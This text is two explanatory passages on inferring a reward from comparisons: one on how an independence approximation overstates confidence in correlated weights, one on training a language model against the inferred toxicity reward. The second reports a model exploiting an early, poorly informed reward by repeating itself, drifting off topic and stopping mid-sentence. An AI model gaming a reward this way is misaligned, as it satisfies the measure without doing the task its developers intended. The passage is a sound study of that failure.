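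For example, suppose two features of a text always have the same value in the data, and each weight starts with a variance of 1. The observer can learn only the sum of the two weights, so the variance of each should never fall below about 0.5. With the independence approximation, each variance falls towards zero as data accumulate. The observer would become confident about both weights and could be badly wrong about a new text in which the features differ.

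Their most useful test was to train a language model on the inferred reward. Training on the reward from the later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. The model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off mid-sentence. The comparisons used to infer that reward probably contained few such texts, so they provided little evidence of how to score them.
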